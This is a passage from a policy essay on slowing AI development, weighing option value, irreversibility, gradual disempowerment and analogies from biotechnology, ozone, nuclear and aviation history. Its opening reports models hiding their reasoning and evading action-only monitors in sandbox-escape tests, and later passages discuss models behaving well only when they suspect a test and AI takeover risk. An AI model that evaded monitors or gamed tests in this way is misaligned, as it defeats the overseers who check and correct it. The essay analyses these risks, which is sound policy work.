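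*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how AI could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Some of this is already happening. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to slip past a monitor that saw only their actions.

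If this continues, the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects at the end could be smaller than he assumes, because researchers would be able to study the system itself but would understand less of what it was doing. This favours slowing down while much of models' reasoning is still visible. However, extra time will reduce the risk much less if researchers spend it training models to pass tests that the models recognise as tests.

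### The difficulty of alignment and the time available

Nobody can yet measure how much a year of safety work reduces the risk, so the choice among three strategies has to rest partly on guesses about how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to do any remote worker's job. Under cooperative development, national laws and international agreements favour careful developers, who then spread defensive AI widely. Under strategic advantage, one country or alliance races to build aligned AI first and uses its lead to hold off dangerous projects. A global moratorium halts frontier development everywhere.

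| Time until such AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

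Cooperation takes time, so it does best in the lower rows. If time is short and alignment is easy, a lead is valuable because the leader can build AI that it controls and use that AI to protect people from misuse. If alignment is very hard, winning the race is worthless, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Even then, cooperative development is the best choice over a period of 20 years or more, because researchers may solve alignment while people benefit from weaker AI.

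The table leaves out how likely each strategy is to be adopted, and a moratorium is the least likely. It also holds the available time fixed, although slowing down would increase it. If pacing turned four years into eight, the world would move from the top row to the middle one, where cooperation can work unless alignment is very hard.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether alignment is easy or hard. One kind of misbehaviour fell by 92% in five months, as we would expect if alignment were fairly easy. But it could also have fallen if alignment were hard, because models might have learned to behave well whenever they suspected a test.

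The break-even rule can still help under this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is so hard that building superintelligence with today's methods would kill everyone, and that otherwise it would be safe. If AI would have prevented every death, a five-year moratorium would lead to the deaths of 3.75% of people now living. With an even chance of producing a method that works, the moratorium would cut the risk by five percentage points, enough to justify the delay. With a one-in-four chance, it would cut the risk by only 2.5 points, which is too little. But if AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a chance of about 4% would be enough.

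## Which steps cannot be undone?

The break-even rule compares delaying with going ahead, but it leaves out what people can still change afterwards. Waiting lets them go ahead later, when they know more, whereas an irreversible step commits them to the result. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea that this difference gives waiting an extra value, which economists now call option value.

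*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to logging. Because logging can be postponed but not undone, waiting can make sense while people are still learning what the forest is worth, even when logging looks slightly better on average.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose deploying it now yields 10 units of benefit. A year later, people will learn whether further use would bring 10 more or a loss of 30, which are equally likely. If nobody can withdraw the system, deploying it now is worth 10 + 5 − 15 = 0 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10, but people will then deploy the system only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. If they can deploy now and withdraw the system after bad news, they get the first 10 as well, so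 deploying now is worth 15.

A plain average would miss the benefit of waiting, because deploying now and never deploying are both worth 0. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the average result of waiting and choosing after the news arrives, minus the average result of waiting with the later choice fixed in advance. Here the option value is 5 − 0 = 5. It can't be negative, because people can ignore the news, and it doesn't depend on people disliking risk. The case for holding back can fail when people can choose how much to deploy, not just whether to, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case holds more widely than economists had recognised.

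Waiting is useful only if people learn something while they wait. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge would arrive whether or not development went ahead. If people can learn about an AI system only by using it, waiting in the example is worth nothing, which is the accelerationists' argument about learning by building. Option value also varies in size. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary factors such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. Option value can decide a close case, but people still need to estimate how likely and how bad the harm is.

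Withdrawal may also fail. If it works with probability w, deployment in the example is worth 15 × w, so it is better than waiting when w is above 1/3. But if the possible loss is 300 instead of 30, deployment is better only if withdrawal works at least about 93% of the time. Withdrawal also has to happen before the damage does, which may be impossible if the danger is an AI takeover.

### Waiting when a rival might not

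Now suppose the developer would bear only 6 of the 30 in losses, and other people would bear the rest.

| Choice | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way to withdraw | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, then choose | 5 | 5 |
| Deploy and withdraw after bad news | 15 | 15 |

The developer goes ahead with or without a rival, although society would wait. A lone developer would wait only if the law made it bear more than 20 of the 30.

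A rival raises that figure. If there is a 50% chance that the rival will take the whole market first, waiting is worth only 2.5 to the developer, and it prefers to wait only if it has to bear more than 25. If the rival is certain to move first, waiting is worth nothing, even to a developer that would have to pay for all the damage. So a liability law that is strict enough to make a monopolist wait may be too weak to make a developer with a rival wait.

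Economists have studied this problem as a contest between companies that can each make an irreversible investment. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) describes research arguing that competition has a "drastic impact" on the value of waiting. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) models companies deciding when to start research on a patent whose value rises and falls unpredictably. In the model, a lone company should wait until the patent is worth β/(β − 1) times the value at which research would just break even, where β is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the patent's value becomes more volatile. With an interest rate of 5% and no expected growth in the patent's value, the company should wait for 1.9 times the break-even value at a volatility of 20% a year, and 3.3 times at 40%.

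If two identical companies compete and the first to invest gets everything, each wants to move just before the other. They end up investing as soon as the expected profit rises above zero, which destroys the value of waiting. That value is greatest when the future is most uncertain. These models include only the companies' own profits, so they leave out harm to other people, which would be another reason to wait but one the companies would have an added incentive to ignore.

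Competition can make companies wait. Weeds finds that when moving first improves the odds of winning the patent but doesn't guarantee it, two competing companies sometimes wait longer than a lone company would, because neither wants to start the race. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) reports a similar result when the second company can enter a market for at most half of what the first one spent, because each hopes the other will go first.

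AI companies save money by following competitors, for example through distillation. But the leading American companies released one frontier model after another in the autumn of 2026, so the fear of being overtaken seems to have outweighed any advantage of going second. Dai and colleagues' result may apply better to safety work that rivals can copy, such as developing a new test, because a company might put off that work in the hope that somebody else will pay for it.

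### How AI choices harden

Every decision is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get the time back. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how hard it would be to return to the earlier state. Many AI decisions are easy to reverse at first but become harder to reverse later, so an attempt to reverse them becomes less likely to succeed.

Publishing a model's weights is an exception, because it is irreversible from the first day. The additional harm may still be temporary. If a rival would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release gives criminals a six-month head start. But if a model stays closed, the developer or its government can withdraw it without consulting customers, as happened in June when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. A hospital that runs downloaded weights can keep using them whatever happens to the developer. This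 independence may be worth more than the power to withdraw a model if the model has modest abilities, but not if it could help somebody start a pandemic.

Dependence builds up more slowly. Suppose a tax office employs 100 specialists and lets 20 go each year as AI takes over their work. If it can recruit and train only ten a year, each year of using AI adds two years to the time it would need to return to the old system. Meanwhile, other organisations may come to rely on its faster service, and the people who knew how the old system worked may retire.

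Dependence does not have to mean a loss of control, however. People depend on electricity and still regulate the companies that supply it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. By that definition, the tax office's dependence would amount to a permanent loss of control only if nobody could make the office change course, even slowly.

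Sunk investment, money that its owner cannot recover, makes political decisions harder to reverse. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre that will earn $14 billion above its running costs. A ban on using it would cost the company $4 billion in expected profit before construction, but $14 billion afterwards. The company therefore has much more reason to fight the ban once it has built the data centre. A long-term contract to buy computing has a similar effect even before construction starts, because the company owes the money whether or not the law lets it train new models. The company may also release a model earlier to pay its bills. A pause in training would cost the company less than a complete ban, since it could still use its chips to run existing models.

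Handing research to AI could be harder to reverse than any of these. If a model has a hidden flaw and helps to build its successor, it may pass the flaw on. People who discover the flaw a year later would have to return to the last model they trust. If each new model takes 120 days, they would lose about three generations, or about twelve if each takes 30 days. A company that went back alone would fall far behind its rivals. It would also need researchers who still understood how to build the older model, and it may have few left if AI has been doing the work.

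Finally, power can become concentrated in ways that are hard to undo. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A small group that controlled capable enough AI would need far fewer people, and it could use the same AI to detect and discourage opposition.

### Losing influence without deciding to

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even small, steady improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces workers, people lose wages and a say in economic decisions. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and can exploit their weaknesses. Each of these losses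 makes the others harder to resist.

Competition can move decisions from people to AI even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose one company requires human approval for all its important decisions and grows by 20% a year, while another lets AI make them and grows by 25%. If they start at the same size, the first will be two-thirds the size of the second after ten years. Customers and investors will have moved most of the economy's decisions to AI, although none of them chose that outcome.

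*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how this could begin. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Those teams may take over much of the important work if they produce it at a lower cost, even if the results fit human values less well. The humans in the teams would still have jobs, so the change would not show up in employment figures.

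*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the capital if nobody paid them to work, so they would receive the income from AI. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. People would also still decide which books and films to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and then agree to prevent it. The notes therefore consider extreme concentration of power more likely. Their rough guess is that all humans losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about ten times less likely than either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

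A citizen whose vote no longer matters is hardly better off because a few dozen other people kept their influence. The tax argument also assumes that the government still wants to share the money, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

The notes' argument about timing is stronger. A sudden takeover may leave no time to react, whereas people could watch a gradual loss of influence, understand it better than they do now and use AI to help reverse it. But they would have to act while they still had enough power to do so, which is the difficulty in the Collingridge dilemma. In the notes' own scenario, about 20 frontier companies compete for customers, and people might fail to act because they choose AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, then adopt beliefs that justify the choice.

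Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. In real societies people organise, strike, pass laws and change their minds, so a trend can reverse or end in open conflict. He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects some of the worst disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives.

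The events of 2026 partly support him. Employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Such resistance makes an unnoticed slide less likely, but it could lead to hasty decisions that are also hard to reverse.

### Restrictions can be permanent too

Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI could produce badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. Some effects of a ban would outlast it. Research teams would break up, investors would put their money elsewhere, and an agency created to enforce the ban would employ people with a reason to continue it. Ending the ban would also come too late for patients who had died waiting for a treatment.

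A country that gives up its lead might never get it back if recursive self-improvement lets the new leader pull away. Even export controls limit Washington's later options by encouraging China to develop its own chips. Once China can make enough good ones, Washington can no longer threaten to cut off the supply.

These dangers can change the decision in the earlier example. Suppose waiting carries a 20% chance that a rival gains a permanent lead, which would mean a loss of 25. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1 on average, slightly worse than deploying a system that nobody can withdraw. Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy and writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions.

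This is a serious problem for the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a possible harm even when it is uncertain. Under the weak version, which few people dispute, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, long tests protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep useful ones from people who need them.

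One of his examples is a proposal to reduce the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water. It would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Expensive rules can also cause deaths by making people poorer; by one careful estimate, one for every $15 million spent. If that disputed figure is right, the proposal would have caused about 13 deaths a year, so a regulator who wanted to avoid every possible death could neither adopt nor reject it.

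Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems usable only because people look at some risks and overlook others. The same problem arises in the debate over AI, where people who want to stop development see extinction as the irreversible harm, people who want to accelerate it see a permanent Chinese lead, and the principle would support both positions.

He still thinks irreversibility matters. He would pay extra to keep options open, and how much would depend on how likely and how large the losses are on every side. For climate change, he thinks the permanent damage from warming justifies the permanent cost of cutting emissions.

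Some losses are also irreversible in another sense, because nothing else can take their place. People who mourn an extinct species do not think a sum of money would make up for the loss. Human extinction and the permanent end of self-government would be losses of this kind, whereas a company can recover from a year of lost profits. But the people who would die during a delay are irreplaceable too, so this is not always a reason to wait.

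The comparison depends heavily on how long a restriction lasts. A one-year pause loses a year of benefits and perhaps part of a lead, while a permanent ban also loses all the later benefits. A pause that reliably ends is therefore much easier to correct than publishing weights or completely handing over research, but a pause that is likely to become permanent may not be.

### Keeping a way back

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advises regulators facing an irreversible harm they do not yet understand to buy an option to prevent it later. In the AI example, being able to withdraw the system raises its value to society from 5, the value of waiting, to 15. Society should therefore pay up to 10 for a reliable way to withdraw it. The developer would pay only 3, because it already values irreversible deployment at 12. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on reversibility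 unless customers or the law require more.

A developer can release a model in stages, giving it to a few testers first, then selling access through its own servers, and publishing the weights much later or not at all. Suppose the developer starts at a tenth of full scale and cannot undo that first release. It gains 1 immediately. If the news is good, it expands and gains 10 more, and if the news is bad, it loses 3. If both are equally likely, the trial is worth 1 + 5 − 1.5 = 4.5 on average, nearly as much as waiting for information that arrives without a release. If people can learn only by using the system, the trial is much better than waiting.

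During a trial, the developer gives up nine-tenths of its early income, and somebody has to decide who gets access first. The trial is safe only if the harm is proportional to its scale. If a tenth of the users could cause the whole loss of 30, the trial would be worth −9. A trial would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would testing before release.

Organisations that depend on AI can keep enough staff, skills and older equipment to manage without it. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI for one day a month. If the AI saves the hospital $10 million a year, those days would cost roughly $330,000 a year, plus the inconvenience. Competition discourages this spending because a rival that skips it has lower costs until something goes wrong. Regulators could require these precautions for essential services, as they already require backup power in hospitals.

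Legislators can set a restriction to expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. This addresses the fear that a temporary measure will become permanent, and it forces supporters to show that the measure still works. But a useful rule can lapse because of deadlock or lobbying. If legislators have a 70% chance of renewing it each time, it has about a one-in-three chance of surviving three renewals. Companies may also wait for the rule to expire instead of adapting to it.

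Whether a rule expires by default should therefore depend on which mistake is harder to correct. If a limit on training lapses by accident, legislators can usually restore it, though they can't recover the lost time. But if a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model lapses for a week, a developer can publish them in that time, and the release can't be undone. A compulsory review would be safer for that ban than automatic expiry.

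Governments can also prepare to slow AI development before deciding whether to do it, as Fist and colleagues recommend. They say any measure should target only development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not create a regulator that a few companies could use against their competitors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give officials some of the information they need by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal models.

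This preparation costs money even if nobody needs it, and companies would have to disclose things they would rather keep secret. Officials could also misuse the power to stop a training run. They would need practice in using it. If every frontier company stopped training for two days a year, each would lose about half a percent of its training time, and inspectors would learn whether they could verify that training had stopped.

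## What other fast technologies show

Nobody has tried a long slowdown of AI, but people have halted, limited or adapted to other technologies while rivals were working on them. The results varied widely, and four things explain much of the difference: how strong the rivalry was, whether outsiders could check compliance, whether people could reverse the harm, and whether a substitute offered similar benefits.

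| Case | Rivalry | Could outsiders check? | Could people reverse the harm? | Was there a substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientific, with little money at stake | Partly, in a small field | Nobody knew | Safer experiments | A seven-month halt held |
| Ozone-depleting gases, from 1987 | Commercial | Yes, from trade records and air samples | Over decades | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
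| Mirror life, since 2024 | Weak so far | Partly | Probably not | Yes, for its main use | Nobody is known to be building it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Intense and military | Only with intrusive inspections | Not after a nuclear war | No | Failed |
| US–Soviet arms limits, from 1972 | Intense and military | Yes, for missile launchers | Not after a nuclear war | No | Launcher limits mostly held, but warheads multiplied |
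| US limits on cryptography, 1990s | Commercial and political | Hardly | No, once code was public | Foreign products | Washington gave up most of them |
| Trading halts, from 1988 | Commercial | Yes, by the exchanges | Mostly | Trading later | Still in use |
| Car safety, from 1966 | Commercial | Yes, by testing cars | Designs, but not deaths | Safer cars | Far fewer deaths per mile |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2020 | Commercial, with one main rival | Poorly, since the regulator relied on Boeing | Regulators could ground the fleet | Older aircraft | 346 deaths |

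### Scientists who stopped

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment because nobody knew what the resulting bacteria might do if they escaped. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally complied.

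About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February and replaced the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The conference also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

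Scientists gave up little in this halt, which lasted seven months and did not affect most of biology. They also had little to gain by cheating, because their field was small and depended on public grants, and they could hardly publish the results.

The rules came under more strain once the research could make money. In 1977 a University of California team, racing to make bacteria produce insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work. The start-up Genentech won the race for human insulin a year later. It had built the gene from chemicals, which let it avoid the strictest rules on human DNA. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

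A voluntary halt can still give officials time to write rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes how researchers later paused work that could make a virus spread more easily, after which the United States adopted policies on such research. The AI staff letter of July 2026 asked for something similar, but its signatories worked for companies selling the technology.

### Gases that had a replacement

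The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to restrain a profitable industry. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Under the protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon decided to phase them out.

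Members of the treaty stopped buying the gases from countries outside it and later stopped selling to them. Staying out therefore meant losing trade, which changed the payoffs much as a fine does in a prisoner's dilemma. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. By 2009 every country had joined.

Substitutes made all this affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed limits for years, but it came to support an international agreement and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements. A company's self-interest therefore doesn't show that a rule is bad, although people who are suspicious of Anthropic's motives often assume that it does. Many of the first replacements warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

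Checking worked, but slowly. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began rising again around 2013. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, after measuring the air, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Five years of cheating was tolerable for the ozone layer, which takes decades to recover anyway, but the same period of secret AI training could decide who leads in AI, or whether anyone stays in control.

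### Mirror life

The molecules of life mostly come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Mirror life would be an organism, probably a bacterium, built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics recognise molecules by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might spread almost unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged in *Science* that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

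Some of the scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria had been working towards it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders had supported related work. The scientists who issued the warning now believe that nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have refused to pay for it.

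Official bodies followed in 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous research they fund from other sources, but stopping private work altogether would need a new law. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a global moratorium. In October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reported that no binding global ban existed.

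People would lose very little by giving up mirror life. Its main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without any living organism.

The dispute is over the intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would help drug makers but also bring a living mirror cell closer. Legislators who want to ban the "precursors" of superintelligence face a harder version of the same problem, because companies already sell systems with these precursor abilities.

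In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that adapting as the technology develops would give little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They advise the United States to work with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is doing so. Scientists from both countries are already involved, and one of the four co-chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

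Restraint on mirror life makes sense because a country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it from a rival's. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a country's own superintelligence would not protect it either. Supporters of acceleration think a country's own AI would protect it, so they can consistently accept restraint on mirror life but reject it for AI.

The success so far is also weak evidence, since experts think mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away and nobody has yet had to give it up when they could have built it soon.

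### Atomic energy before and after satellites

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

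*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and fears about sovereignty. One concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Goldstein and Salib give a similar reason why China would refuse a pacing deal that kept it in second place.

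Secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long either, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a warning to anyone who plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord argues that ideas would leak even with wartime security, and rivals would stay close behind. That counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry towards advanced AI and pause at the end, unless rivals have agreed to pause too.

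Later agreements applied to tests and weapons that each country could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small ones from earthquakes. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and in 1972 the two superpowers limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

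Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, however. A thousand missiles with three warheads each counted the same as a thousand with one, so both countries added warheads while keeping to the limit. Better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute in the same way, because they let developers train more capable models without exceeding it.

The treaty that banned biological weapons, also from 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

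The superpowers needed a reason to agree on nuclear limits as well as a way to check compliance. One work in Hatz's review argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from restraint. Washington and Beijing don't yet share a view of AI that would give them an equally strong reason for restraint.

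### Code that crossed borders

In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption away from criminals and foreign adversaries. It classed encryption software as a munition, and for several years it generally let companies export only products with short keys, often 40 bits. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held the keys to unlock them, but few people wanted to buy one.

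A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to try enough of them to find the right one. Strong encryption software was already spreading. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Supporters later exported its code legally as a printed book, which people overseas could scan. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the export limits in 2000.

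The failed control also left a security hole that lasted 15 years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak "export" encryption, which their servers still supported.

Open-weight AI models spread much as PGP did. But anyone with an ordinary computer and enough skill could write an encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge number of scarce chips. Governments therefore have a way to limit frontier AI that they never had with cryptography.

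### Brakes that people added after a crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. A year later the exchanges adopted automatic trading halts. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow down by nearly 1,000 points, but it recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but a five-second pause in one futures market seems to have helped end it. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

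These halts work under intense competition because everyone has to stop at once, so nobody falls behind by stopping. The triggers are set in advance, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic whether the danger is real. AI companies could agree in advance on similar triggers, such as a model escaping from a test. But an exchange can stop trading because all the orders pass through it, whereas no single organisation controls every large training run.

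A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced stock trading halts that took effect when the market fell 5% and 7%. It suspended them within days, after they had closed the market twice. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. AI developers might similarly rush a training run if they expected a limit soon.

Car safety took much longer. By the end of 1951, a million Americans had died on the roads, but Congress did not pass a national car safety law until 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the manufacturers. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and when Chevrolet outsold it, many in the industry decided that safety didn't sell. Ford may have lost those sales for other reasons, but the belief discouraged the kind of race to the top that Amodei hopes for.

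Deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three-quarters since 1966. The law was only partly responsible, because the rate had already been falling for decades and roads and medicine also improved. The new rules worked best when drivers didn't have to do anything. Manufacturers had to fit seat belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. States then began to require people to wear them. People could learn from each crash because no single crash threatened the whole country.

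### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has strict regulators, expensive lawsuits and customers who care about safety, but commercial pressure still contributed to two disasters. In 2010 Airbus launched a more efficient version of its best-selling jet. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

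Boeing wanted pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing left the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become.

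The first Boeing 737 MAX crash killed 189 people in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than a few hundred discounts of $1 million. The threat of liability, which Sacks expects to make AI companies careful, failed to make Boeing careful because the people under pressure to deliver the aircraft underestimated the danger. They also controlled much of what the regulator knew. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since each AI company chooses its own auditor. Embedded evaluators would help only if they could see what the company would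 prefer to leave out.

### How common is restraint?

The cases so far are well known, so they may be unusual. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, looks for less familiar ones in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller never got to build a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

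Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people commonly slow valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills 500,000 people a year. She also points out that nobody has a reason to build a machine they expect to kill them, whatever their rivals do. This gives most AI developers no reason to stop, because they expect to survive.

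*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, looks at three cases more closely. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives, but drug companies did not do it.

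AI Impacts doubts that anyone was as tempted as these figures suggest, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public. A company that could keep 1% of a $1 trillion benefit would have gained $10 billion. AI companies can charge for much of what they create, so they would lose more by holding back. Taboos can also break quickly. After one journal editor defied the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

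Nobody can work out from these lists how often restraint succeeds. Maas thinks they leave out many cases, since an unbuilt technology leaves few records. But he and Grace went looking for cases of restraint, and neither had a full list of the times when people were tempted. If people were tempted 320 times, 160 cases of restraint would mean they held back half the time. If they were tempted 16,000 times, it would mean they held back 1% of the time.

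Some of the cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. Even in the three cases that AI Impacts investigated, caution is hard to separate from cost. The lists do show that people don't always build whatever is powerful and profitable, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of restraint with AI.

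### What is different about AI

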